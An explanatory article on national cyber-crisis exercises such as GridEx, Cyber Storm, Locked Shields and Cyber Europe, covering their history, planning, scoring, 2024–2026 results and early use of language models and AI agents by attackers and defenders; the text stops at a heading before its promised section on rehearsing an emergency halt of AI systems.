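# National cyber-crisis exercises: how GridEx, Cyber Storm and Locked Shields work, what they have found, and how one could rehearse an emergency halt of AI systems

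## What national cyber-crisis exercises are and where they came from

A cyber-crisis exercise is a rehearsal for a large attack on computer systems. The people who would have to handle a real attack, from control-room engineers to press officers and ministers, work through an invented one, usually over a few days, while observers note where the response stalls. Afterwards the organizers write an after-action report on what happened, what they found and what should change. The 2023 edition of GridEx, the North American electricity industry's exercise, had more than 15,000 participants from about 250 organizations, according to NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience*. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, enforces mandatory security standards for the power grid.

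An exercise of this kind assumes that an attacker has already got in, and tests whether a utility, its neighbours, the regulator and the police can together work out what is happening and agree on a response. This differs from a penetration test, in which a company hires hackers to look for holes in its own network. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs the national exercise series Cyber Storm. Most of the aims listed in CISA's *Cyber Storm* concern people more than machines: practising decisions across agencies, checking that warnings travel through the intended channels, and finding ways to share sensitive information without revealing trade or national secrets.

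### Tabletop, distributed play and live-fire

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through a crisis in a room without operating any systems. A facilitator describes the situation, and the group discusses who would call whom and decides what to do. This format suits questions of authority, such as whether a minister may order a power company to disconnect a customer, and it is short enough for chief executives to attend. Its weakness is that it does not test whether participants could do what they say they would. They may plan to restore systems from a backup that does not work, or to call the regulator on a number that is out of date.

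In distributed play, organizations take part from their own workplaces and all respond to one shared scenario. They learn of events through injects, the scripted messages that move the story forward. The SANS Institute, a security training company, describes the 2025 GridEx as two days of play from the workplace, with a control cell near Washington that manages the exercise and collects the lessons. Because hardly anyone has to travel, this form can grow to thousands of people. It also tests things that a discussion cannot, such as whether the night shift knows whom to warn, or whether a message still makes sense after three departments have forwarded it.

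The attack exists only in the script. HSToday's *CISA's Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises* (2026), a reprint of a CISA announcement, stresses that Cyber Storm never touches live systems. A player reads that a server has failed, decides on a response and later reads whether it helped. Distributed play therefore gives poor evidence of whether staff could find a real intruder or how long repairs would take, because the planners have to supply those answers.

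In a live-fire exercise, defenders protect working computer systems, built for the purpose, against a team that really attacks them. Outcomes depend on what happens on those systems, so if a team claims to have removed an intruder, the organizers can check whether the intruder is still there. The systems sit on a cyber range, an isolated network of real and virtual machines where an attack can do no outside harm. The best-known example is Locked Shields, which the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) runs from Estonia. In 2026, 16 teams spent two days defending the power grids, 5G networks, satellite systems and battle-management systems of an invented country called Berylia against roughly 8,000 attacks, according to CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026).

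Berylia is fictional, so a team that defends it well demonstrates skill but shows very little about the condition of its networks at home. Planners have tried to narrow that gap in two ways. In Cyber Coalition, NATO's own annual exercise, national teams used to defend an imaginary ally, but in 2026 they defended digital versions of their own countries (The Irish Times, 2026). Liberty Eclipse, which the US Department of Energy funds, goes further and uses real equipment. Idaho National Laboratory describes utility staff on an island with its own standalone grid, keeping energized substations running for five days through continuous attacks that caused power fluctuations and stressed the equipment.

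Liberty Eclipse had a little over 300 people on the island, though, while GridEx has had 15,000 players. So far, exercises with more realistic equipment have involved fewer organizations, and organizers can learn little from a few hundred specialists about whether a whole industry can coordinate. They partly address this by combining formats. GridEx VIII, the 2025 edition, had distributed play on 18 and 19 November and a tabletop on 20 November, according to the American Public Power Association (2025), which represents publicly owned utilities. Locked Shields adds legal questions, press work and national-level decisions to the technical contest.

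### From military tests to national series

Armed forces were early to run cyber exercises because they could attack their own networks without anyone else's permission. In June 1997 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff ran Eligible Receiver 97 without warning most of the defenders. A team from the National Security Agency broke into Defense Department computers using publicly available methods and tools. The exercise also covered attacks on civilian power and emergency-telephone systems, but only on paper, because the military did not own those systems and could not attack them. Every exercise about civilian infrastructure since then has faced the same limit.

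Cyber Storm, which Congress mandated, covered the civilian side. CISA calls the first edition, in February 2006, the first government-led full-scale cyber exercise. It involved over 115 organizations from four sectors: information technology, communications, energy and air transport. Two years later, Cyber Storm II included 18 federal agencies, nine states, five countries and more than 40 companies. Cyber Storm III, in September 2010, included 60 companies and 12 foreign partners. The government used it for the first proper test of the new National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which was supposed to settle who does what in a cyber emergency.

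For Cyber Storm IV, the organizers replaced the single large event with 15 smaller tabletop and distributed exercises, partly to bring in states and agencies that had never done one. They returned to a single distributed event in March 2016 with Cyber Storm V, which had more than 1,200 registered players.

In Europe, the push for these exercises came from a cyberattack on Estonia in April and May 2007. After the government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn, floods of junk traffic knocked the websites of the country's parliament, ministries, banks and newspapers offline. Estonia was a NATO member and already unusually dependent on online services. CCDCOE opened in Tallinn the following year and has organized Locked Shields annually since 2010. Most teams connect remotely from their own countries, so thousands of people don't have to travel to Estonia.

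GridEx followed in November 2011. The Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), a part of NERC, hosts it. According to Security Magazine (2021), GridEx began as a plan for a tabletop exercise between the industry and the government and grew into a distributed exercise, with 75 organizations in the first year and more than 500 in 2019.

The European Union also has a civilian series, Cyber Europe, organized by the EU Agency for Cybersecurity. The Brussels Times (2026) reported that about 5,000 experts took part in the latest edition, which simulated an attack on rail and maritime networks. The US National Guard also runs a live-fire exercise, Cyber Shield. *Cyber Shield 2026 validates Guard cyber readiness for critical infrastructure defense* (Ramírez-Rodríguez, 2026) describes it as the Defense Department's longest-running and largest unclassified cyber defence exercise.

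| Series | Organizer | Interval | Main form | Latest edition | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridEx | E-ISAC (NERC) | Two years | Distributed play, then a tabletop | GridEx VIII, November 2025 | Over 370 organizations |
| Cyber Storm | CISA | Two years | Distributed play | Cyber Storm IX, April 2024; Cyber Storm X due in fall 2026 | Over 2,200 people in 2024; about 2,000 expected in 2026 |
| Locked Shields | CCDCOE | One year | Live-fire | 2026 | Over 4,000 people from 41 nations |
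| Cyber Coalition | NATO | One year | Live-fire, with national teams connecting remotely | 2026 | About 1,800 people from 34 countries |
| Cyber Europe | EU Agency for Cybersecurity | Two years | Distributed play | June 2026 | About 5,000 people |
| Cyber Shield | US National Guard | One year | Live-fire | July 2026 | Over 1,000 people, with 23 partner nations |

The figures in the last column need some care because they mostly come from the organizers, who have reason to prefer large numbers, and because a "participant" can be anyone from an engineer who played for two full days to a manager who read the messages as they came in. The number of organizations and the number of people can also move in opposite directions. GridEx had more than 500 organizations and 7,000 people in 2019, or about 14 people per organization. In 2023 it had half as many organizations and twice as many people, or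 about 60 per organization. RTO Insider's *NERC Flags Communication, Coordination in GridEx VII Report* (2024) noted that the 252 organizations in 2023 were the fewest since 2013 and the second fall in a row.

*Over 370 Organizations Take Part in GridEx VIII Grid Security Exercise* (Kovacs, 2025) reported that participation rose by nearly 50 percent in 2025. Part of that rise was recovery from a low point, and the total was still well below the 2019 level. Earlier GridEx reports had recommended that more small and medium-sized utilities take part, and their participation rose by 70 percent. Kovacs attributes some of the overall growth to new options that made taking part easier. NERC published its lessons from GridEx VIII on 2 March 2026 and plans the next exercise for 2027 (American Public Power Association, 2026).

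### Why the exercises cross sectors

Many electricity companies hold exercises by themselves, but a company exercising alone has to make assumptions about the other services it depends on. Suppose an attack cuts the power to a region. Mobile-phone masts and telephone exchanges switch to batteries and then, where they have them, to diesel generators, which run for as long as somebody delivers fuel. When the backup power runs out, the power company can no longer reach its repair crews in the field, so repairs slow down, and the telephone company cannot bring its masts back until the power returns. A plan that either company wrote alone would probably have taken the other's service for granted.

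Players in GridEx VI, held in 2021, found that strained communications could "essentially halt the grid restoration process", according to HSToday's account. Natural gas, water and telecommunications companies joined the electricity industry for the 2025 edition.

Cyber Storm handles the problem by changing which sectors it focuses on. Cyber Storm II included chemicals, rail and pipelines. Cyber Storm V gave hospitals and shops dedicated roles for the first time, and Cyber Storm VI, in 2018, was designed around manufacturing and transport. The 2024 edition, Cyber Storm IX, began with an intruder in networks modelled on those of food and agriculture companies. According to HSToday, the damage spread from the factories to distribution and then to grocery shops, where the payment systems failed, while media reports of delays and errors confused the public. A food producer has little control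 over card payments and would not normally think to rehearse with the companies that process them.

### Who takes part

Operators are the companies and public bodies that run the infrastructure, including utilities, banks, railways and hospitals. They bring staff and equipment, and they know things nobody else does, such as how long a substation can run unattended. In most countries, only they can make repairs, so a government that wants power restored depends on a utility's crew to drive out and close the breaker.

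Sector bodies act as intermediaries between the operators and the government. The most important kind in American exercises is the information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, through which the operators in one sector exchange security warnings. The E-ISAC does this for electricity. In congressional testimony, its chief executive, Michael Ball, described a watch that runs around the clock and works closely with the Department of Energy, the FBI and other agencies, as well as with the oil, gas and water industries (Ball, 2025). Sharing is voluntary, and a utility might well hesitate to report a weakness to the E-ISAC because the center's parent, NERC, also enforces the grid's security standards. NERC therefore keeps the E-ISAC organizationally separate from its enforcement staff.

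An ISAC can also represent members who are too small or too numerous to play individually. Eight US states took part fully in Cyber Storm V, while others joined through the Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments. Ten ISACs took part in Cyber Storm II, and the Department of Homeland Security worked with them to find companies willing to play in Cyber Storm III.

Government agencies bring intelligence about the attacker, powers of arrest, contacts abroad and the legal authority to give certain orders, all of which the operators lack. They also use the exercises to test plans that haven't been tried yet. Cyber Europe 2026 was the first EU-wide test of the 2025 Cyber Blueprint, a framework that assigns roles in a cyber crisis. It also tested the EU's Cybersecurity Reserve, which supports the response to serious incidents.

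Ireland's contingent at Cyber Coalition 2026, for example, brought together more than 90 people in a Dublin barracks, according to The Irish Times. They came from the regular and reserve forces, the National Cyber Security Centre, the health service and the power company ESB, and a group from the Massachusetts National Guard joined them. ESB sent 18 people, its largest team so far, and the planners chose the energy sector for the Irish scenario because so many ESB staff were taking part. The team also included lawyers to work out what Ireland could lawfully do in response to an attack and how it could cooperate with other countries.

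## How a distributed exercise is planned and run: Cyber Storm and GridEx

Cyber Storm IX, the 2024 edition, took about 18 months of work for three days of play. CISA based it on the principles of the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP), the method US agencies use for all kinds of emergency exercises, including those for hurricanes. Under HSEEP, the organizers first decide what they want to test. They then write a scenario that requires players to do it, run the exercise, evaluate what happened and plan improvements. If planners start with an exciting attack instead, the people they meant to test can easily end up with nothing to decide.

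GridEx follows much the same steps. PJM, which runs the high-voltage grid in all or part of 13 US states, prepared its own regional part of GridEx VIII. *2025 NERC GridEx VIII November DTS Meeting* (Figuli, 2025) lays out the schedule for PJM's members. The table compares it with the calendar in CISA's after-action report, *Cyber Storm IX* (2024).

| Step | Cyber Storm IX | GridEx VIII at PJM |
|---|---|---|
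| First planning meeting | 15 December 2022 | 29 May 2025 |
| Work on the scenario with participants | Core scenario presented 22 August 2023 | Talks with each organization, July to September 2025 |
| Timed list of events | Drafted 12 December 2023 | Frozen 30 September 2025 |
| Final planning meeting | 12 March 2024 | 30 October 2025 |
| Play | Three days in April 2024 | 18 and 19 November 2025 |
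| Report | September 2024 | 2 March 2026, from NERC |

### Objectives and recruitment

About 100 people joined the first Cyber Storm IX meeting online to discuss the exercise's concept and objectives. CISA's final list had four objectives: test the response to an attack, clarify who does what, assess how information travels, and review national cyber policy. These are very broad, and because none sets a standard, such as how many hours a warning may take to reach a food company, nobody can say afterwards whether the participants met them. Each organization could add narrower aims of its own.

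Recruitment started after that meeting. Participation is voluntary, so CISA has to persuade organizations to join. In its recruitment sheet, CISA (2022) offered companies a "no-fault learning environment", contacts across government and industry, and a say in how the findings are interpreted. The last offer presumably helps recruitment, but it also gives the organizations being tested some influence over the conclusions.

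GridEx offers more concrete incentives to take part. PJM's control-room operators could earn up to about 16 hours of continuing-education credit by taking part in every activity. Graham (2025), in *GridEx VIII*, notes that utilities can also count the exercise towards mandatory security standards, one of which requires them to test their incident response plans at least every 15 months.

The 2024 exercise focused on food and agriculture, so CISA brought in 30 private organizations from the sector, their ISAC, the Department of Agriculture and the Food and Drug Administration. Many newcomers had never taken part in an exercise like this, so CISA held six smaller events beforehand: three seminars for states and three tabletops, including one for the food sector alone.

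### One core scenario, many local versions

The planners of Cyber Storm IX invented a hostile group, the NS9 Snakes, and gave it a rootkit called ADAMWare, malicious software that hides itself while giving an attacker deep control of a system. They built it on paper from real vulnerabilities that a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked in 2016, and added some invented ones that no defender could have known about.

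ADAMWare got in through mistakes in how companies used the cloud, meaning computing that they rent from a provider. Under what the industry calls the shared responsibility model, the provider secures the underlying machines and the customer must secure whatever it puts on them, including passwords, user accounts and settings. In the scenario, customers developed software carelessly and had poor control over who could log in and what each user could do. Once inside, the attackers could move between systems, copy files and make themselves administrators.

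A single story like this can't fit more than 200 organizations. Some had few applications that outsiders could reach over the internet, so the planners gave the attackers other routes. Staff at some organizations received phishing emails, and staff at others visited a website that the attackers had infected because they expected them to go there. A lead planner in each organization worked out with CISA what should go wrong locally. These planners know things that CISA doesn't, such as which warehouse system would stop deliveries if it failed. But someone who helped write the injects can't also respond to them as a player, and in a small security team that may be the person who would lead the real response.

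The local versions then go into the Master Scenario Events List (MSEL), the timed list of every inject. CISA's planners used their final meeting to check the timing, the links between sectors and the actions that players would probably take. Planners have to guess at those actions because one event often depends on the response to the last. If the players switch off a server at ten o'clock, an inject at eleven that describes damage to that server makes no sense, and somebody has to rewrite the inject on the spot.

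NERC divides the work the same way. Its *Grid Security Exercise GridEx IV Lessons Learned* (2018) has one part on developing a baseline scenario and another on customizing it. At PJM in 2025, the companies that own power lines and power stations had until 5 September to submit injects, and the list was final seven weeks before the exercise began.

Utilities also needed their training simulators to start with the same lines and generators in service, so PJM asked every company with a simulator to save the state of the grid at 6 a.m. on 4 September. The simulators were to assume a temperature of 77°F (25°C) throughout. The national scenario included a heat wave, so this mild setting suggests that regions could depart quite far from the script.

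PJM also collected everyone's contact details in October, then tested the phones on 3 November and the notification system a week later. These checks are sensible, since a wrong number could waste a morning for dozens of people. But they also make the contact lists look more reliable than they would be in a real attack, when nobody would have checked them two weeks earlier.

### Play and exercise control

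During play, CISA had about 100 planners at its headquarters in Arlington, Virginia. They formed exercise control, the group that releases injects, plays absent parties, watches for problems and can stop the exercise. They also ran simulated news and social media, which they updated as play went on.

Players at a food company received injects describing what the intruder had done to their systems. They had to decide whether a few faults were bad luck or an attack, and if an attack, whether it had come through the cloud. When play ended, some organizations still hadn't discovered that they had a cloud incident.

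Players then had to decide whether to call their cloud provider. CISA had arranged for provider employees to sit in a simulation cell, a part of exercise control that plays outside parties, and help players investigate. They received far fewer calls than the planners expected, and most were about locked accounts, lost data and network connections. CISA infers that companies are slow to contact their providers, but acknowledges that many had built up their own expertise and may not have needed help. Since some players never discovered the cloud problem, there are at least three possible explanations for the low number of calls, and the exercise can't distinguish between them.

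Many of the companies that did call were surprised that a provider can see very little of what a customer keeps in the cloud, so it couldn't tell them which files the intruder had reached. Most hadn't studied their service-level agreement, the part of the contract that sets out how much help they get and how fast. Others had bought their cloud services through a reseller and had no direct contact at the provider. Players also practised the "break glass" process, an emergency way around the normal security controls for a customer who has lost access to an account.

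By this point the trouble had spread along the food supply chain to shops, where payments were failing, and security staff could no longer handle it alone. Executives had to weigh restoring systems against keeping goods moving. Lawyers had to consider the exposure of sensitive data. Press officers had to decide how much to admit to a simulated public that was reading about delays and errors, while engineers were still unsure of the cause. Companies often didn't know when to bring in lawyers, press staff or senior managers, or what to tell them.

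Federal agencies had to judge the combined effect of all this. They jointly scored the incident on a national severity scale and went through the steps for setting up a special coordination group, though they activated it only notionally. The exercise did not disrupt any actual deliveries or shop tills, but it involved real staff working with their own contracts and response plans, and it showed how long they took to find the right colleague.

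### Debrief and report

Play ends with a "hotwash", a discussion held while memories are fresh. CISA followed it with questionnaires, separate debriefs and an after-action meeting, and combined the feedback with observers' notes from the exercise. PJM set aside one hour on 3 December, two weeks after GridEx VIII, to collect lessons from its region.

Most of this material consists of participants' assessments of their own performance. CISA's report labels its recommendations "stakeholder-derived". Participants can easily notice that a plan confused them, but they are less likely to notice that they misread a warning.

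### Cyber Storm VIII and Cyber Storm X

Two years earlier, the planners of Cyber Storm VIII had used a similar structure with a different target. In the scenario, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm VIII* (2022), an attacker called Network Controller had written DVER, an exploit for a flaw that nobody else knew about. It let the attacker move through both office networks and industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment. According to a CISA press release (2022), some organizations faced ransomware and others data theft. The 2022 exercise already included variants with phishing emails and infected websites, so the 2024 planners seem to have reused much of its design and moved it to the cloud.

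The 2022 edition also had a classified companion, ICE STORM 2022, for the intelligence agencies. Its players practised stripping secret details from their reports so they could pass the rest to companies in Cyber Storm. For the first time, agencies from the United States, Canada, Australia, the United Kingdom and New Zealand wrote and issued a joint security advisory during play. A month later, several of the US agencies published a real advisory about attackers who could take full control of industrial devices. CISA presents the exercise advisory as a sign of close cooperation. That is fair, but these agencies already worked together, and there is no way to tell whether the rehearsal sped up the real warning.

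CISA lists Cyber Storm X as "slated for fall 2026". Searches of the web and the news in autumn 2026 found no report that it had taken place and no published scenario. Organizers have an obvious reason to keep a scenario from players until the exercise is over. The announcement that HSToday reprinted mentions geopolitical activity, compromised edge devices (equipment such as routers, where a network meets the internet) and AI risks, but as threats to infrastructure in general, which doesn't show that they are part of the scenario.

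### GridEx VIII: a sporting event, a heat wave and a hostile state

Far more is public about the latest GridEx. Developments Today's *War-Gaming the Grid's Worst Day*, an article based on reporting by IEEE Spectrum, describes a scenario in which a fictional country is hosting an international sporting event during a heat wave. Visitors and heat have already pushed electricity demand close to what the grid can supply. A hostile state then attacks the grid with drones, ballistic attacks (usually gunfire, in the electricity industry's use of the term) and vandalism. The 2026 World Cup and the 2028 Los Angeles Olympics inspired the scenario.

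Other accounts give the same outline. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) also lists the sporting event, the drones and military threats. Utility Dive, reporting on NERC's findings, adds that in one part of the scenario several drones targeted a transformer station and the switchyard that connects a nuclear power station to the grid. The American Public Power Association describes the threats as both cyber and physical, but the press coverage is mostly about drones and gives little detail on the cyberattacks.

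Each element makes the operators' work harder. The heat wave leaves hardly any spare capacity, so losing one large station matters much more than it would in mild weather. The sporting event adds political pressure to restore power quickly, perhaps to the stadium first. When cyberattacks and physical attacks coincide, an operator who loses contact with a substation doesn't know whether to send a network engineer or the police.

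PJM divided its version into stages called moves. Move 0 took place in the week before the exercise, presumably so that planners could plant early warning signs, and Moves 1 to 4 filled the two eight-hour days of distributed play. In distributed play, control-room operators, security teams and press officers respond to injects. This can test whether they follow their procedures, and whether a report from one utility reaches its neighbours and the E-ISAC in a usable form.

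On the third day, NERC held an invitation-only tabletop for industry executives and government officials. They discussed problems that control rooms could not solve, such as drones. US aviation rules leave utilities unable to act against a drone until it is on the ground, Utility Dive reported, so an operator can follow the procedure perfectly and still lose a transformer. Executives and officials can discuss who should have the power to stop the drone. NERC's report on GridEx VIII includes recommendations from both levels of the exercise, according to the American Public Power Association.

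Holding the two levels on separate days makes both easier to organize, and executives need to give up only one day. But the exercise then can't test how orders pass from one level to the other. For example, the executives might agree on Thursday that utilities should cut power to some districts to protect a hospital. The operators who would carry out that order finished playing on Wednesday, so nobody finds out how long it would take to reach them or whether they would question it.

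### What the design leaves out

The most obvious problem is that planners have to fit a national crisis into two working days. PJM ran its exercise in real time, using the real date, but real intruders may stay hidden for months, and a large replacement transformer can take even longer to arrive. Players can decide who gets the only spare transformer, but the exercise ends before anyone has to go a summer without one. Cyber Storm has the same problem with the start of an attack. If the injects reveal the intruder on the first morning, players get no practice in finding one, but if the clues are too subtle, some players miss them, as happened in 2024, and never reach the part of the exercise that the planners cared about.

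The exercise is also not completely separate from live systems. PJM posted its drill messages on its ordinary web page for emergency procedures. Participants had to set a filter to "Only" to see the drill, and everybody else had to set it to "Exclude". This gives operators valuable practice with the tool they would use in an emergency, but someone who picks the wrong setting could mistake the drill for a real emergency or miss a real one.

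Organizations have some control over how hard their exercise is. PJM let them choose their level of participation. The E-ISAC goes further with "GridEx-in-a-Box", a reduced version for small utilities with two short scenarios, one physical and one cyber. As Graham explains, a utility can pick the ready-made injects that suit it and leave out the rest, or skip live play and use a set of slides for a tabletop. Without such options, many small utilities wouldn't take part. A conscientious planner may well pick the inject that the company is least prepared for, but one who mainly needs to satisfy the testing requirement has an incentive to choose an easy one. The total of over 370 organizations is therefore a poor guide to how many faced a severe test.

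Finally, players can learn how an absent organization would behave only from whoever stands in for it. CISA handled this well with the cloud providers, because their own employees answered the questions and knew what a contract would allow. A planner imitating a foreign government or a supplier knows much less. The planner can also answer a call immediately, while a real supplier in a national emergency would have hundreds of other customers trying to get through.

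## How a live-fire exercise is run and scored: Locked Shields

In Locked Shields, unlike in Cyber Storm and GridEx, planners don't decide what the attackers have broken. The attackers have to break it themselves, and the defenders can stop them. The organizers therefore need a network that is safe to attack, a skilled team to attack it, and a way to compare defenders who made different choices.

### The range and the teams

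Every defending team gets its own copy of the same network. In 2018, when 22 teams took part, each copy had 140 machines running 1,425 services, such as websites and remote logins (Pihelgas, 2019, *Design and Implementation of an Availability Scoring System for Cyber Defence Exercises*). The exercise included Siemens industrial controllers, flight controllers and Ericsson 4G mobile network equipment, as well as ordinary Windows and Linux computers.

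The organizers name the teams by colour. The blue teams defend, and only they compete. In the fictional scenario, each blue team is a rapid-reaction team sent to help Berylia against its neighbour Crimsonia, and the red team attacks for Crimsonia. The green team builds and maintains the range. The white team manages the exercise, including the legal and media tasks. A yellow team tracks the overall situation and checks the blue teams' reports against it.

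*Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises* (Mäses, Maennel and Brilingaitė, 2022) describes another group inside the white team, the user simulation team. Its members play ordinary office workers who try to use Berylia's systems and open a support ticket when something doesn't work. If the red team needs somebody to open an infected file, it asks a simulated user to do so, and the exercise assumes that the user was fooled. Blue teams therefore get practice in dealing with the result, but not in preventing staff from being fooled.

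The red team works through a list of objectives, but some of its members are better hackers than others, so a blue team might face an unusually good attacker. The organizers hold workshops beforehand to even out the difference. The attackers usually go after data first and try to knock systems offline only in the final stages.

### From familiarization to the last attack

Teams start preparing long before they see the network. For the 2026 edition, a NATO team began working with Norway and Iceland in September 2025 and held workshops in Belgium, Norway and Iceland, according to *NATO teams up with Norway and Iceland* (2026) by NCIA, NATO's communications and information agency.

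The most detailed public account of what happens next is a master's thesis, *Evaluating Blue Team TTPs Against Cyber Threats* (Tammsoo, 2026). Tammsoo interviewed members of four of the 18 blue teams from 2024 and compared their answers with the official scores. The four teams, which he calls F, H, J and P, had between 118 and 285 members each. A member of Team P, which had 205, still complained that not every machine had its own defender, a level of staffing that few real organizations could achieve.

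Teams have a day to study the network before the attacks begin. Team H used this time to look for weaknesses and plan its first day. Team J rehearsed its opening moves and found that some of its scripts from earlier years no longer worked because the organizers had changed the environment.

The attacks fill two eight-hour days, each split into two phases. In the format Pihelgas describes, the first 30 minutes are free of attacks and scoring so that teams can patch and secure their machines. Team P automated everything it could for that half hour and worked mostly by hand afterwards. Team J had a detailed plan for the first hour, but because of a misunderstanding nobody ran the script meant to block the red team's attacks through users. Those attacks succeeded throughout the first phase.

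Team F took a different approach and put each of its web applications in an isolated environment instead of patching it. One member argued that the red team already knew every hole, so patching 19 out of 20 was no better than patching none. The attackers could still deface pages and steal data, but they couldn't bring down the web servers or get from there into the rest of the network.

During play, a team has to decide quickly who should work on what. Members of Team H had 5 to 15 minutes to solve a problem before they had to pass it to someone more senior. Team J kept an "ambulance" group of its best people for the hardest cases. Team J also regained control of a captured Linux machine because one defender still happened to have a session open on it. When Team P lost a machine, it restored the application from a backup onto another machine and redirected the traffic there.

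Meanwhile, other members write reports for fictional commanders, one on the general situation and one on the attackers in each phase. Forensic specialists search files for traces of an intruder and enter their answers into a system that marks most of them automatically. Lawyers and press officers receive injects with deadlines, and press officers may have to give live interviews. The teams also depend on each other, because some of their networks are part of a shared infrastructure and they may have to open connections to a neighbour to keep electricity flowing.

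### How the points add up

Technical tasks usually count for 65 to 75 percent of the score, according to Mäses and colleagues, and non-technical tasks make up the rest. The organizers change the exact weights each year. Teams earn points for keeping services running and lose points when attacks succeed. Human graders mark reports, legal answers and media work from 0 to 12, and the scoring system converts each grade into points based on the task's importance.

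In 2018, the organizers scored availability with a formula that Pihelgas gives. If a service is worth W points and runs for a fraction U of the time, the team receives W^U points. The table applies this formula to a service worth 1,000 points over the 16 hours of play. The 90 percent row is Pihelgas's example, and the other rows follow from his formula.

| Share of time running | Time down | Points |
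|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 1,000 |
| 99% | About 10 minutes | 933 |
| 95% | 48 minutes | 708 |
| 90% | 96 minutes | 501 |
| 50% | 8 hours | 32 |

The curve was harsh because real companies often expect their systems to run 99.9 percent of the time. In 2021 the organizers replaced it with an S-shaped curve, on the theory that users tolerate a short outage, then rapidly lose patience, and finally stop caring whether the service works 5 or 10 percent of the time. Mäses and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown real users behave this way.

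The organizers make uptime worth as much in total as defence against attacks. If only successful attacks counted, the best defence would be to unplug everything, because a disconnected computer is almost impossible to attack from outside.

In the 2024 results that Tammsoo published, the average team received 24,087 points for availability and usability, lost 8,938 to attacks, and finished with 54,246 across all categories. A team that matched the averages in every other category but disconnected everything at the start would avoid the loss of 8,938 points but forgo the 24,087, leaving it with about 39,100. It would probably do even worse in practice, since it would have very few attacks to write reports about.

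Teams also harm themselves in less drastic ways. Mäses and colleagues say that downtime usually comes from overprotective defenders, because the red team leaves most attacks on availability until late. In 2024, Team P's web firewall blocked legitimate connections and Team H's security settings cut off remote access to some machines.

Some teams have tried to fool the scoring system. They set up dummy services that answered any request, or replaced a working website with static copies of its pages. Others could try to identify the scoring server and let only that server in. The organizers responded by changing the server's addresses every 5 to 10 minutes, varying the interval between checks and disguising the checks as visits from a normal browser. To detect dummy services and static copies, a script might log in to an online shop, buy something and then verify that the order exists. The simulated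 users also check the services, and the white team can deduct points for cheating.

### What the 2024 scores reveal

Team P won in 2024. The table groups some of the official categories in Tammsoo.

| Category | Team P | Team J | Team H | Team F | Average of 18 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | 16,463 | 15,634 | 14,908 | 16,368 | 15,420 |
| Usability | 10,371 | 9,752 | 8,411 | 9,120 | 8,667 |
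| Successful attacks | −4,658 | −4,291 | −9,610 | −6,361 | −8,938 |
| Situation and threat reports | 13,989 | 16,267 | 13,782 | 14,714 | 14,251 |
| Forensics | 8,518 | 7,989 | 8,406 | 6,210 | 7,608 |
| Legal | 14,478 | 12,158 | 14,505 | 9,511 | 12,226 |
| Strategic communications | 4,667 | 4,851 | 4,667 | 4,789 | 5,192 |
| Resets, bonuses and penalties | −775 | 167 | 0 | −350 | −394 |
| Total | 63,053 | 62,527 | 55,069 | 54,003 | 54,246 |

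(The averages in the thesis add up to about 200 points less than the average total it gives.)

Team F had half as many people as Team H, yet it lost fewer points to attacks and kept its systems more available and more usable. On those three measures together, it was more than 5,400 points ahead. Team H still finished above it, mostly because its lawyers earned almost 5,000 points more, and its forensic specialists added another 2,200. A government that looked only at the totals would conclude that Team H was slightly better prepared for a cyberattack, even though Team F was clearly better at the narrower job of keeping a network running under attack.

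The total depends on how much weight the organizers gave a good legal answer relative to a working server, and a different weighting would have reversed the order of these two teams. Rewarding legal skill is still reasonable, since it matters in a real crisis.

### The 2026 edition

The organizers held a final rehearsal, the Partners' Run, on 25 and 26 March 2026. According to the University of Tartu (2026), 16 teams from universities, companies and defence organizations took part, and the university's joint team with the Estonian Defence League won for the second year running. The teams faced around 6,000 attacks. The main event followed on 22 and 23 April, with 16 multinational teams and, by CCDCOE's count, about 8,000 attacks.

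The main addition was an election system. Dan Ungureanu, who directed the exercise, presented it as a way to train experts to protect democracy as well as power and air defence. CCDCOE announced the system on the opening day but gave no technical details.

A joint Latvian–Singaporean team won Locked Shields 2026, a team from Germany, Austria, Luxembourg and Switzerland came second, and a French–Swedish team came third, according to *Latvia-Singapore team claim top spot at NATO's Locked Shields 2026* (LMT, 2026). LMT is a Latvian company with seven employees on the winning team, but *Locked Shields 2026* (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, 2026), an account of the Romanian contingent, gives the same order. A Polish–Czech team came fourth (*NÚKIB, as Part of the Polish-Czech Team, Placed Fourth in Locked Shields*, CZDEFENCE, 2026), and a Hungarian–Korean team came ninth (*Locked Shields 2026*,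 Szöllősy, 2026).

The results are hard to turn into a ranking of countries because the partnerships change. CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025) lists Germany with Singapore and Poland with France among that year's top three teams. Germany, Singapore and France returned to the top three in 2026 with different partners. That suggests they send good people, but the results don't show how much each country contributed.

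### AI in attack and defence

A CCDCOE representative told Rozouvan (2026, *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise*) that the most novel lesson of 2026 was about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The representative called them a "massive force multiplier" for both sides that had not existed in its current form a year earlier.

On the attacking side, Security Blue Team's *Locked Shield 26* (2026) describes malware that the company built for the exercise and calls AI-powered. Because the vendor is describing its own product, the account is better evidence that AI was present than that it was effective.

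Defenders were already using language models in 2024, when a member of Team P used one to draft quick replies to the simulated users. Those users later rated Team P lower than Teams F and J for friendliness and helpfulness, though the drafted replies may not have affected the ratings.

By 2026 some teams had gone much further. On the website of the software company Dynatrace, Pihelgas (2026) describes his work with an AI research team from Swiss, Dutch and NATO institutions. The team has explored whether AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves) can sort alerts and pick out the incidents most likely to interrupt a service. In one experiment, several machines had the same vulnerability, and a separate agent on each found it at a different time. The other agents could have found it much sooner if the first had passed on its finding. Pihelgas expects specialized agents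 that exchange information to work better than a single general assistant.

NCIA also tested AI tools with the NATO team in April. Neither NCIA nor Pihelgas reports how a team performed with and without AI, so the size of the advantage is unknown. Locked Shields would be a good place to measure it, because every team defends the same network and the organizers already record the results.

### What players learn

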